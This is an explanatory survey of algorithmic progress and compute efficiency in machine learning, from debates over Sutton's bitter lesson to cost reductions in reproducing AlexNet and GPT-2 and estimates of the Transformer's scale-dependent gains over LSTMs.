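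In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) disputes this reading. Sutton's essay concerns the knowledge of the researchers who build a system and leaves out the knowledge of the people whose writing goes into the training data. Rogers thinks readers went wrong by applying the analogy with chess and Go to language models. A game-playing program can generate as many games as it needs, choose which positions to learn from, and get equally reliable information from each. Developers of language models must use text that people have already written, and its quality depends on why people wrote it.

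Rogers argued in a March 2026 talk that scaling has made AI more dependent on human knowledge. She asked why developers need to scale up data along with compute if compute is the answer. Developers also select training text to improve scores on particular benchmarks, which she compares to the old practice of writing hundreds of language rules by hand, except that hundreds of examples now replace each rule. The examples cover common patterns almost automatically but can miss rare ones, and developers can't easily tell which are missing. Rogers doesn't think text written by models removes the dependence on people, because those models learned from people too. She concludes that progress will always require human contributions where human knowledge is a large part of what a model has to capture, and that the field should credit and reward the people who make them.

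Sutton agrees with a good deal of this. He gave his fullest answer in Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, where he called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they use massive computation and will improve with more of it "up to the limits of the Internet", but are also a way to put in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the approach that loses. Silver and Sutton (2025) make the same prediction for AI in general in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The obvious model for this prediction is AlphaZero, a project David Silver led.

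Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add experience afterwards. Sutton granted that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad", and speculated that this is because people get locked into it. He also described the bitter lesson as an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

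In 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* explains that they start from the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is too large for any model to learn everything in advance, so a system has to keep learning while it works. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

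Oak Lab also aims for efficiency. It wants to build a trillion-parameter system that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Brooks cited the same figure against Sutton in 2019, comparing the brain's 20 watts with the 2,500 watts that a self-driving car's computation required. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI* describes the lab's first research post. Standard training adjusts all the parameters in response to each error, so a network learns noise along with real patterns. The lab's algorithm learns which signals are predictive and gives credit only to those. It did better than standard training in the lab's own tests, but the lab is still far from its goal.

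### Is learning from text a general method?

There is a good case that Sutton and Rogers both misplace the line between general methods and those that rely on human knowledge. The procedure for training a language model contains almost nothing about language, and it works on English, Japanese or computer code. Patel told Sutton that supporters of language models regard them as the only scalable way anyone has found to turn huge amounts of compute into learning about the world. The wording of Sutton's 2019 essay gives them some support, since he counts learning as one of his two general methods and never required that the data come from a particular source.

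The dependence on human text has also weakened since developers added training by trial and error. A model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Rogers's objection to synthetic text applies only partly to these attempts, because the checker adds information the model didn't have, such as whether a proof is valid or whether code runs.

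Learning by trial and error still depends on human text at the start. It needs some successes to learn from, and Patel argued that language models, which are trained on human text, provide them. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a specific 100-token proof about once in 10^470 attempts. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because even a badly played game of chess ends in a result.

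Sutton has since conceded a point that fits this view. In a June 2026 talk, reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention. He said models that only imitate lack the evaluation, but he named several systems that have it and are capable of true discovery, including AlphaFold, the mathematics system AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Claude Code runs on a language model, so by Sutton's own standard, starting from human text evidently doesn't rule out discovery.

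Trial and error has reduced the need for people to write answers, but people still have to decide what models practice and how to mark it, and then build the problems and checkers. Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. It quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who points to the billions of dollars that developers spend on doctors and other specialists to write questions and worked answers. Millidge calls this a "large-scale reprise of the expert systems era", after the programs that stored specialists' rules as code. Rogers makes a similar point about the training that follows pretraining, which by some accounts needs more knowledge engineering than pretraining did.

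### What the knowledge saves

Building knowledge into a model lowers its cost by reducing the data and compute it needs. In the collision experiment, this cut the FLOP required by a factor of at least nine. For a university group with a few thousand laboratory measurements, the saving in data may matter more, because more GPUs can't make up for missing measurements. This access effect mostly benefits people with small budgets or rare data.

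A developer with a large dataset gains less from building in the symmetry, since the network can learn it from the data and a plain transformer runs well on existing hardware. The saving may therefore shrink as budgets grow, as it did when vision transformers overtook convolutional networks, though the results on molecular forces are a serious exception.

Training on human text spares language models the trial and error that people did before they wrote anything down. Developers get much of this benefit for little more than the cost of collecting the text. But they can collect the existing text only once, and in Patel's account even supporters of language models expect most future compute to go into learning from experience. As that happens, human text will account for a smaller part of a model's cost, although training may still depend on it to get started.

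How soon these savings run out matters a great deal to people choosing a method. Nielsen complains that "ultimately" in Sutton's essay could mean in five years or in a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero's approach, tried in 1997, would have lost badly to Deep Blue. A shortcut that stops helping after ten years is still worth using in a project that has to deliver in two.

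## The falling cost of matching AlexNet and GPT-2

The best evidence for more efficient techniques comes from reproducing old results. If a later team matches a famous system with a fraction of the compute, that fraction measures how much methods have improved. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for AlexNet (2012) and GPT-2 (2019).

### AlexNet with a forty-fourth of the compute

AlexNet became known for its results on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. Their own copy of AlexNet had a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, meaning that the right category was among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained later networks from open-source code and counted how many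 passes over the photographs each one needed to reach that score. They then calculated the compute by multiplying the passes by the number of photographs and the FLOP per photograph.

By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which works out at a halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have made chips about 11 times better over the same period. The saving came partly from fewer passes and partly from less calculation in each one:

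| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in FLOP per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much calculation per pass as AlexNet, but it learned so much faster that it still came out ahead.

Hernandez and Brown credit several techniques for the savings. Batch normalization keeps the numbers that pass between layers in a steady range, and in one earlier test it cut the compute needed to match an existing network by a factor of 14. Residual connections let a signal skip past a layer. Sparse designs leave out many of the connections between layers, and architecture search uses a program to try out designs. Choosing the right size also helped. Shrinking ResNet-50, a popular network, to suit AlexNet's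 level of accuracy cut compute by a factor of 2.1. None of these techniques relies on knowledge of what the photographs show, so Sutton's objection to built-in knowledge hardly applies to them.

The figure of 44 depends on how the gain was measured. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the later networks' schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the parameters at each step. This smoothing often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold. They left out savings from lower-precision arithmetic and from keeping GPUs busier, which would have increased the figure. They think their method underestimates progress overall, because it measures gains only after a capability exists.

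### DAWNBench and fast.ai

A small team's training budget is in dollars rather than FLOP. DAWNBench, a contest that Stanford researchers opened in late 2017, ranked entries by the time and money taken to train a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. The organizers' first entry cost $2,323. According to Hernandez and Brown, the cheapest entry cost $12.60 within a year of the contest's announcement. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) puts the cost at over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

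Better algorithms explain only part of the drop in price. The FLOP needed for roughly the same accuracy fell about tenfold in four years, while the price in the contest fell 184-fold in less than a year. The rest must have come from newer chips, cheaper cloud services and programs that used the hardware more fully.

The best-known entrant was fast.ai, a small group that teaches deep learning in free online courses. In April 2018 its co-founder Jeremy Howard and a handful of students and volunteers trained a ResNet-50 in just under three hours on one rented Amazon machine with eight GPUs. Google was faster with a large block of its own TPUs, but fast.ai beat an Intel entry that used 128 machines. Howard described the work in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for $25*. Its main ingredients were these:

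- **Small images first.** The team began with pictures 128 pixels on a side and moved to larger ones later. A picture of that size has about a third as many pixels as the usual 224 by 224, so a convolutional network does about a third of the calculation. Early in training, the network is still learning coarse shapes and loses little from the blur.
- **A different learning-rate schedule.** The researcher Leslie Smith had found that raising the learning rate to an unusually high value and then bringing it down could train some networks in a tenth of the usual steps. The gain on ImageNet was smaller, but fast.ai still needed far fewer passes than the customary 90.
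- **Lower precision.** The GPUs did most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which the newest chips handled much faster.
- **Spare machines.** Amazon rents out idle machines at a discount and can take them back at short notice. At the normal price the run would have cost about $72, so this saved almost two thirds of the bill without removing a single FLOP.

Howard, Andrew Shaw and Yaroslav Bulatov cut the time to 18 minutes that August, using 16 of the same machines for about $40. The run was faster than Google's TPU entry, but it took 4.8 machine-hours, compared with about three in April, so it cost more. They did it by keeping 128 GPUs working together efficiently, which is a technique for using more hardware.

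### GPT-2 for forty dollars

The cost of matching GPT-2 has also fallen. OpenAI trained the largest version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 of Google's TPU devices for a week. Each device rented for $8 an hour at the time, so the training would have cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, spent years trying to match it for under $100. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026) reports that he succeeded on 29 January 2026 with nanochat, a small open-source program for training language models. His target was GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests of reasoning and knowledge.

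nanochat keeps a leaderboard of later improvements. Each run uses one machine with eight H100s, and the costs below assume $24 an hour.

| Date | Hours | Cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 168 | $43,000 | OpenAI's original, on TPUs |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 | $73 | first nanochat model to beat it |
| 2 February 2026 | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit arithmetic, larger model |
| 5 February 2026 | 2.76 | $66 | larger batches |
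| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 | $48 | new training text |
| March 2026 | 1.80 | $43 | about 20 changes that AI agents found |
| by June 2026 | 1.65 | $40 | further tuning |

The agents' result comes from The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). The 1.65-hour record appears in *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (lzwjava, 2026), an AI-written log of someone else's training run. If that time is right, the cost has fallen by a factor of about 1,100 in seven years.

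These prices cover one successful run and leave out the failed experiments, which surely cost Karpathy and his contributors far more than $40.

### Splitting up the fall

Karpathy attributes the gains to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a quick guess at how much each contributed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He suggests that the 600-fold fall in cost to $73 combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from optimizing programs for the hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data.

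FLOP counts offer a rough check on Byrnes's breakdown. nanochat's documentation gives about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for its model, 48 times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-2. Byrnes's factors for algorithms and data, which reduce the FLOP count, multiply to 40. Dividing the total fall in cost by 48 leaves a factor of about 12 for cheaper and better-used chips, where Byrnes has 15. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, and the estimate of its compute could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

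In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, *Meek Models* co-author Hans Gundlach breaks down an earlier part of the fall in cost, up to Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of GPT-2 for $672. He attributes a factor of about 10 to the price of hardware and 3 to a lower FLOP count, which leaves a little over 2 for software and everything else. However, the hardware figure assumes a speed that an H100 reaches only with 8-bit numbers, or with matrices in which half the entries are zero. The chip is about half as fast in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, which lowers the hardware factor to about 5.5, close to Byrnes's guess, and raises the remaining factor to about 4.

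Between 2024 and January 2026, the cost fell another ninefold on the same kind of chip at nearly the same rental price, so hardware contributed very little to this drop.

The contribution of data is the hardest to judge. Changing the training text alone cut nanochat's training time by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat's first record used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, which probably resembles the questions in CORE more closely. Some of the apparent saving over GPT-2 may therefore come from this closer match to the test, and a nanochat model with GPT-2's score could well be worse than GPT-2 at something CORE doesn't measure.

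### The NanoGPT speedrun

In a related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train on a fixed set of text and try to reach a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on eight H100s. Karpathy reached that loss on the same text in May 2024, when he trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). The same job takes 45 minutes on eight H100s.

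By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, classified every record. Fairly shallow or moderate changes account for a factor of about 21. One contributor gained 30% by switching to a newly released software library. Ideas taken directly from papers and libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and inventions made for the contest only 1.6.

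One of those inventions, Muon, is an optimizer, the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its parameters. It first appeared in the speedrun's third record, and Chinese developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the speedrun's model.

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes how the time fell from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 in October 2026. A run at that speed costs about four and a half cents. The method looks up short sequences of tokens, called n-grams, and gives the network hints about what may come next. A small network then doesn't have to store common phrases in its own parameters. Large networks have plenty of room for those phrases, so the method will probably save them less.

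The evidence is mixed on whether other speedrun gains carry over to larger models. Gundlach found similar savings at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly greater at the smaller size, and found no speedrun technique that clearly works better at larger scale. Karpathy adapted most of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun, but some of them failed in his larger model, and one of his lessons is that "small-scale tuning doesn't transfer".

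METR (2026) estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that a further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of skilled labor, worth roughly $2,500. METR then had AI agents try to improve on the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. The best agents made real improvements, but they were more cost-effective than people only for the first few thousand dollars of spending. A run at that record costs about 57 cents, so a 1% speedup saves about half a cent, and recovering the $2,500 would take more than 400,000 runs. The same 1% would save $1 million for a developer about to spend $100 million on a single run. Purely as an investment, efficiency research is therefore worth most to whoever does the most computing, provided the technique still works at that scale.

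### Green AI

While fast.ai was showing that training could be cheap, other researchers worried about its rising cost. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum (2019) estimated the energy use of several language systems. Their most famous figure was 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including fuel. That estimate was for an architecture search at Google that covered thousands of designs, though many people repeated it as the emissions from training a single language model. The estimate for BERT, a well-known language model of the time, was about 1,400 pounds.

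The figure for the search was also far too high. David Patterson and colleagues at Google, who had access to the company's records, calculated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that the real emissions were 88 times lower. Strubell's team had assumed that Google tried out full-sized models on ordinary GPUs in an average data center. Google had mostly used small stand-ins, and it ran them on its own more efficient equipment. Patterson's team also pointed out that a search happens once, while everyone who uses the resulting design saves energy. The corrections are fair, but Strubell's team had to guess because Google had not published the numbers.

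*Green AI* (2019), by Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah Smith and Oren Etzioni, asked researchers to report the FLOP behind each result alongside its accuracy. It also asked them to show how accuracy changes with the compute budget, so that a team with little money could publish a result that was good for the compute it used. The paper used "Red AI" for research that improves results by using massive compute, and "Green AI" for research that takes the compute into account. In its formula, the compute behind a result grows with E × D × H, where E is the compute needed to process one example, D is the size of the training set and H is the number of tuning experiments. Papers rarely report H, yet it can easily be the largest factor. In a sample of papers from three leading conferences, between 75% and 90% aimed at better accuracy, and few aimed at efficiency.

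The proposal did fairly well at getting researchers to disclose their compute use. NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, now uses a checklist to ask authors how much compute their experiments took, and the main language-processing conferences ask for model sizes and GPU-hours. Researchers have also written tools that log a program's energy use. But reviewers still mostly reward the better score. DAWNBench stopped taking entries in 2020 in favor of MLPerf, an industry benchmark that ranks training runs by time, not price.

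Disclosure got worse for the models that use the most compute. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from its technical report (2023), citing competition and safety. The European Union's AI Act has since required developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption for regulators, though not for the public.

### A target that stood still

All these reductions in compute are for a fixed level of performance, but the best systems kept improving. Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Over the same period, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold. Developers of the largest models could benefit from both trends, so Hernandez and Brown multiply the two figures to estimate a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, though they call this speculative.

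Pilz and colleagues use a slower growth rate, with the compute used in the largest training runs doubling every six months since 2010, but that is still about a 4,000-fold increase in six years. Over that time, cheaper chips would have given a laboratory with an unchanged budget perhaps eight times as much compute. The ratio of the largest run to its own would therefore have grown about 500-fold. Better algorithms do not change that ratio if both sides can use them, so the access effect did not bring the small laboratory any closer to the frontier.

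The cost of matching GPT-2 has also fallen, by about a thousandfold. Over the same period, training compute growing at the rate Epoch AI reports would have risen about 30,000-fold. According to nanochat's documentation, talking to the finished model is like talking to a kindergartener.

How much this objection matters depends on what the model is for. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further gains in accuracy are worth almost nothing, and a company that sorts mail benefits only from a lower price. Researchers can also use a cheap model to test ideas. A 12-layer nanochat model trains in about five minutes, and Karpathy tests many of his changes at that size before he pays for a longer run.

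## The Transformer and the savings that grow with scale

The savings on AlexNet and GPT-2 were measured at one fixed and fairly modest level of performance, so a technique that saves a factor of ten in a small training run might not save the same factor in a run a million times larger. For most techniques, the factor seems to stay roughly constant. The main exception is the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use. Its advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, appears to grow as compute increases.

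### How an LSTM and a Transformer read

LSTM stands for "long short-term memory". The network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. It repeats the same steps for every token:

1. It turns the token into a list of numbers and combines this with its summary of the text so far.
2. From the combination it calculates "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each memory entry to keep and how much new information to add.
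3. It updates the memory.
4. It produces a new summary from the memory, uses the summary to predict the next token, and moves on.

In the sentence "The keys that my brother left in the car are missing", the verb depends on "keys". An LSTM has to carry the fact that the subject is plural through seven intervening words, in a memory that also holds everything else it may need later.

A Transformer can look back at the earlier words directly:

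1. It turns every token into a list of numbers and marks its position in the text.
2. From each list it calculates three more, called a query, a key and a value.
3. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. The better the match, the higher the weight.
4. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights and passes the result through a small network.

This comparing and adding up is called attention, and a model repeats steps 2 to 4 in each layer. When it predicts the word after "car", it can give "keys" a high weight no matter how far back "keys" appears.

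During training the whole text is known in advance, so a Transformer can process all its positions at once. For a text of 1,000 tokens, an LSTM needs 1,000 consecutive steps, because each step starts from the result of the last, while a 12-layer Transformer needs 12, one per layer. Each of the Transformer's steps consists of large matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs well. But the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, from about 500,000 per layer for 1,000 tokens to 2 million for 2,000. When a Transformer generates text, it also has to produce new tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it.

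Parallel reading reduces waiting time but doesn't reduce FLOP. The comparisons below count only FLOP, so they leave out much of the Transformer's practical advantage.

### The gain as a function of compute

A compute-equivalent gain can vary with the compute budget, so in general it is a function, f(C), rather than a single number. When the old method needs compute C to reach a certain loss, the new one needs C/f(C). If f grows from 2 at 10^18 FLOP to 50 at 10^24 FLOP, a researcher who tests the new method only at 10^18 FLOP will miss most of its value.

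A gain that grows with scale steepens the line relating compute to reducible loss on logarithmic axes. This makes progress over many years harder to measure, because compute budgets grew over the same period.

### An estimate of 22,000

The best-known attempt is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, on standard test sets of Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. About 231 had usable figures for loss, size, data and date. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of training data counts for more every year, by a constant percentage. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

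At this rate, efficiency improved about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute budgets grew about a million-fold over the same period, so scaling contributed more than better methods. Later papers often quote the 22,000 figure for 2012 to 2023, the span of the dataset.

Ho and colleagues called their own extrapolation naive. They did not observe a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, anywhere in their data. When they looked directly at models that matched Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, they found that the required compute halved about every 12 months. They also warned that some techniques might help only at large scale, and others only at small scale.

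Parker Whitfill raises a more basic objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The fitted formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill points out that laboratories differ, and that they choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. Suppose a laboratory with excellent methods can beat its rivals with a modest dataset and stops there. The observations will then include good results from little training data, so the fit will attribute little of the improvement to extra data and much of it to the passage of time.

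There is some evidence of this. In controlled experiments, the exponent that describes how fast loss falls with more data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit puts it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so as a first pass Whitfill suggests that the rate is about nine times too high. Because the correction divides the exponent of growth, applying it literally would reduce 22,000 to about 3. Whitfill doesn't make that claim, since the two exponents could differ for other reasons. The bias can also run the other way, if the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, the same statistical method gave 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the correlation between methods and data.

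Anson Ho, first author on the 22,000 estimate, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Whitfill suggested addressing it with experiments in which the researcher sets the compute and the method independently.

### Taking the Transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this on a small scale. They published the paper in November 2025 and later revised it; the figures here are from the revised version unless stated otherwise. They began with ablations, in which they swapped one component of a network and measured how much more compute it then needed. Their Transformer had 3.6 million parameters, and the target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

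| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the numbers before attention | Rescale them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

None of these doubles efficiency. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, gives a predicted 21.7-fold gain in efficiency for a modern Transformer over an LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly, they found a 7.9-fold gain.

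Their explanation is that components adapt to each other. An old part performs worse in an otherwise modern network than it did among the parts it was designed for, so a test that swaps one part at a time makes each improvement look bigger than it was. The size of this effect is uncertain. They reverted four changes made since 2017 together, which should have shown a combined gain of 3.55. The fitted curves put the gain at 1.33, but the individual training runs put it at 2.7, much closer to the prediction.

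Three other kinds of progress were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. They allowed a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a total gain of about 76 for small models. Even on these generous assumptions, the gain is about 290 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' total.

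### The widening gap

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor in the way the gain changes with compute. They trained a range of Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, all on the same collection of web text. After subtracting a floor of 1.9, they fitted

L − 1.9 = 39.7·C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, and

L − 1.9 = 86.2·C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer.

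Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 14% of the LSTM's reducible loss and 19% of the Transformer's. This difference compounds as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

The formulas also give the gap at losses well below the range of the experiments. The first two gains come out slightly below 7.9 and 29 because the published exponents are rounded.

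| Reducible loss | Transformer compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 8.3 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 210 |
| 0.8 | 7.1 × 10^21 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2,900 |

At the compute budgets of 2017, the estimated gain is about 77-fold. Hernandez and Brown had found a similar factor, 61, when comparing a Transformer with a 2014 network on English–French translation. Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate was only 9.6, but their model used the same exponents for Transformers and older networks, so it could hardly have detected a steeper line for Transformers.

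The changes made since 2017 had much less effect on the slope. An early-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the newer design. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gains from later components as independent of scale, but this is an approximation. If the trends continued to 10^22 FLOP, the small difference in exponents would bring the newer design's advantage to about a factor of two.

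### Splitting a budget between parameters and data

The second technique whose value grows with scale is a better way to divide a training budget between model size and training text. The compute needed to train a standard Transformer is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling one on a fixed budget means halving the other.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. Later researchers traced this advice to several mistakes. The experiments were small, they left out the parameters that represent the tokens themselves, and they used the same warm-up period for every model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. They demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla, and the name stuck to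 the rule. Their formula for the loss is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The second term is the loss that comes from limited model size, and the third comes from limited data. Gundlach and colleagues use this formula to compare the two rules. With a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, it gives these results:

| | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 5.8 billion |
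| Training tokens | 43 billion | 373 billion |
| Loss from limited model size | 0.094 | 0.195 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.433 | 0.236 |
| Total loss, including the floor of 1.69 | 2.22 | 2.12 |

Kaplan's rule produces a large model trained on too little data. Moving compute from parameters to data raises the second term by 0.10 but lowers the third by 0.20. A developer who follows Chinchilla's rule can reach Kaplan's loss of 2.22 with about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a compute-equivalent gain of 3.7. The model is also much smaller, so it costs less to run. The exact split is uncertain, because this version of the formula gives 64 tokens per parameter, while the usual rule of thumb from the same research is about 20.

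The gain grows with the compute budget. By the same formulas, it is only a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, because Kaplan's rule was nearly right in the range where it was tested, but it reaches about 18 at 10^24 FLOP. The technique requires no new kind of network and costs nothing to adopt, but a university group training a small model would have gained almost nothing from it.

These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens. For the same compute budget, Kaplan's rule would have given roughly 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. By Hoffmann's formula, GPT-3's split needed about 3 times as much compute as the optimal split, while Kaplan's would have needed about 11 times as much. Ho and colleagues similarly estimate a two- to fourfold saving for the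 large models of the time. The historical gain was therefore probably smaller than the formal comparison suggests.

### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the compute budgets of 2023. They used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which follows the average trend among notable models and is only about a twenty-fourth of what GPT-3 used in 2020. Their reconstruction has three factors:

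- **352** for the change from the LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule.
- **3.7** for the change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's.
- **2.6** for improvements that don't depend on scale, including the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts.

Before rounding, these factors multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total and the Transformer alone for 72%. Gundlach and colleagues derived the Transformer's 352 by extrapolating the gap between the LSTM and a well-balanced early Transformer, about 1,300-fold, and dividing it by the Chinchilla figure of 3.7. An error in the Chinchilla figure would therefore change how the gain is divided between the two but not the total.

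They put the remaining gap to 22,000 at a factor of 6.5. The gap is wider than that, because 22,000 covers nine years and 3,360 covers eleven. Halving every 8 months for eleven years would give about 90,000. But 3,360 corresponds to a halving time of about 11 months, well within Ho and colleagues' interval of 2 to 22 months, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

The experiments count against the most extreme reading of Whitfill's correction. If methods had improved only threefold in nine years, a Transformer could not have beaten an LSTM by a factor of 29 in a direct test.

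### How far to trust the reconstruction

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Gundlach and colleagues mention an earlier study of speech models that also found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs. But some researchers have found that exponents change little between designs, and the figure of 3,360 depends on a very long extrapolation.

Anson Ho described the first version as "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. The LSTM's curve must be extrapolated even further, since an LSTM would need more than 10^25 FLOP to match the 2023 Transformer. Even the 29-fold gap probably relies on the fitted curve, because an LSTM with 20.5 million parameters and 40 tokens per parameter uses about 10^17 FLOP, and reaching the stricter target would take about eight times that according to the curve.

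Small errors in the exponents can greatly change the total over such a wide range of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their preferred figure is a reasonable central guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for optimizers. Researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with the right batch size and other settings.

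Gundlach and colleagues also tested techniques that had already become standard, which favors those that kept working as models grew. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach's follow-up on the NanoGPT speedrun, partly makes up for this. It estimates that efficiency at small scale grew about 1.6-fold a year, nearly the same as the earlier paper's estimate for models trained with 10^18 FLOP. For 2019 to 2023, however, the speedrun implies a 6.8-fold gain and the earlier paper only a 2.9-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that the earlier paper missed some innovations from those years.

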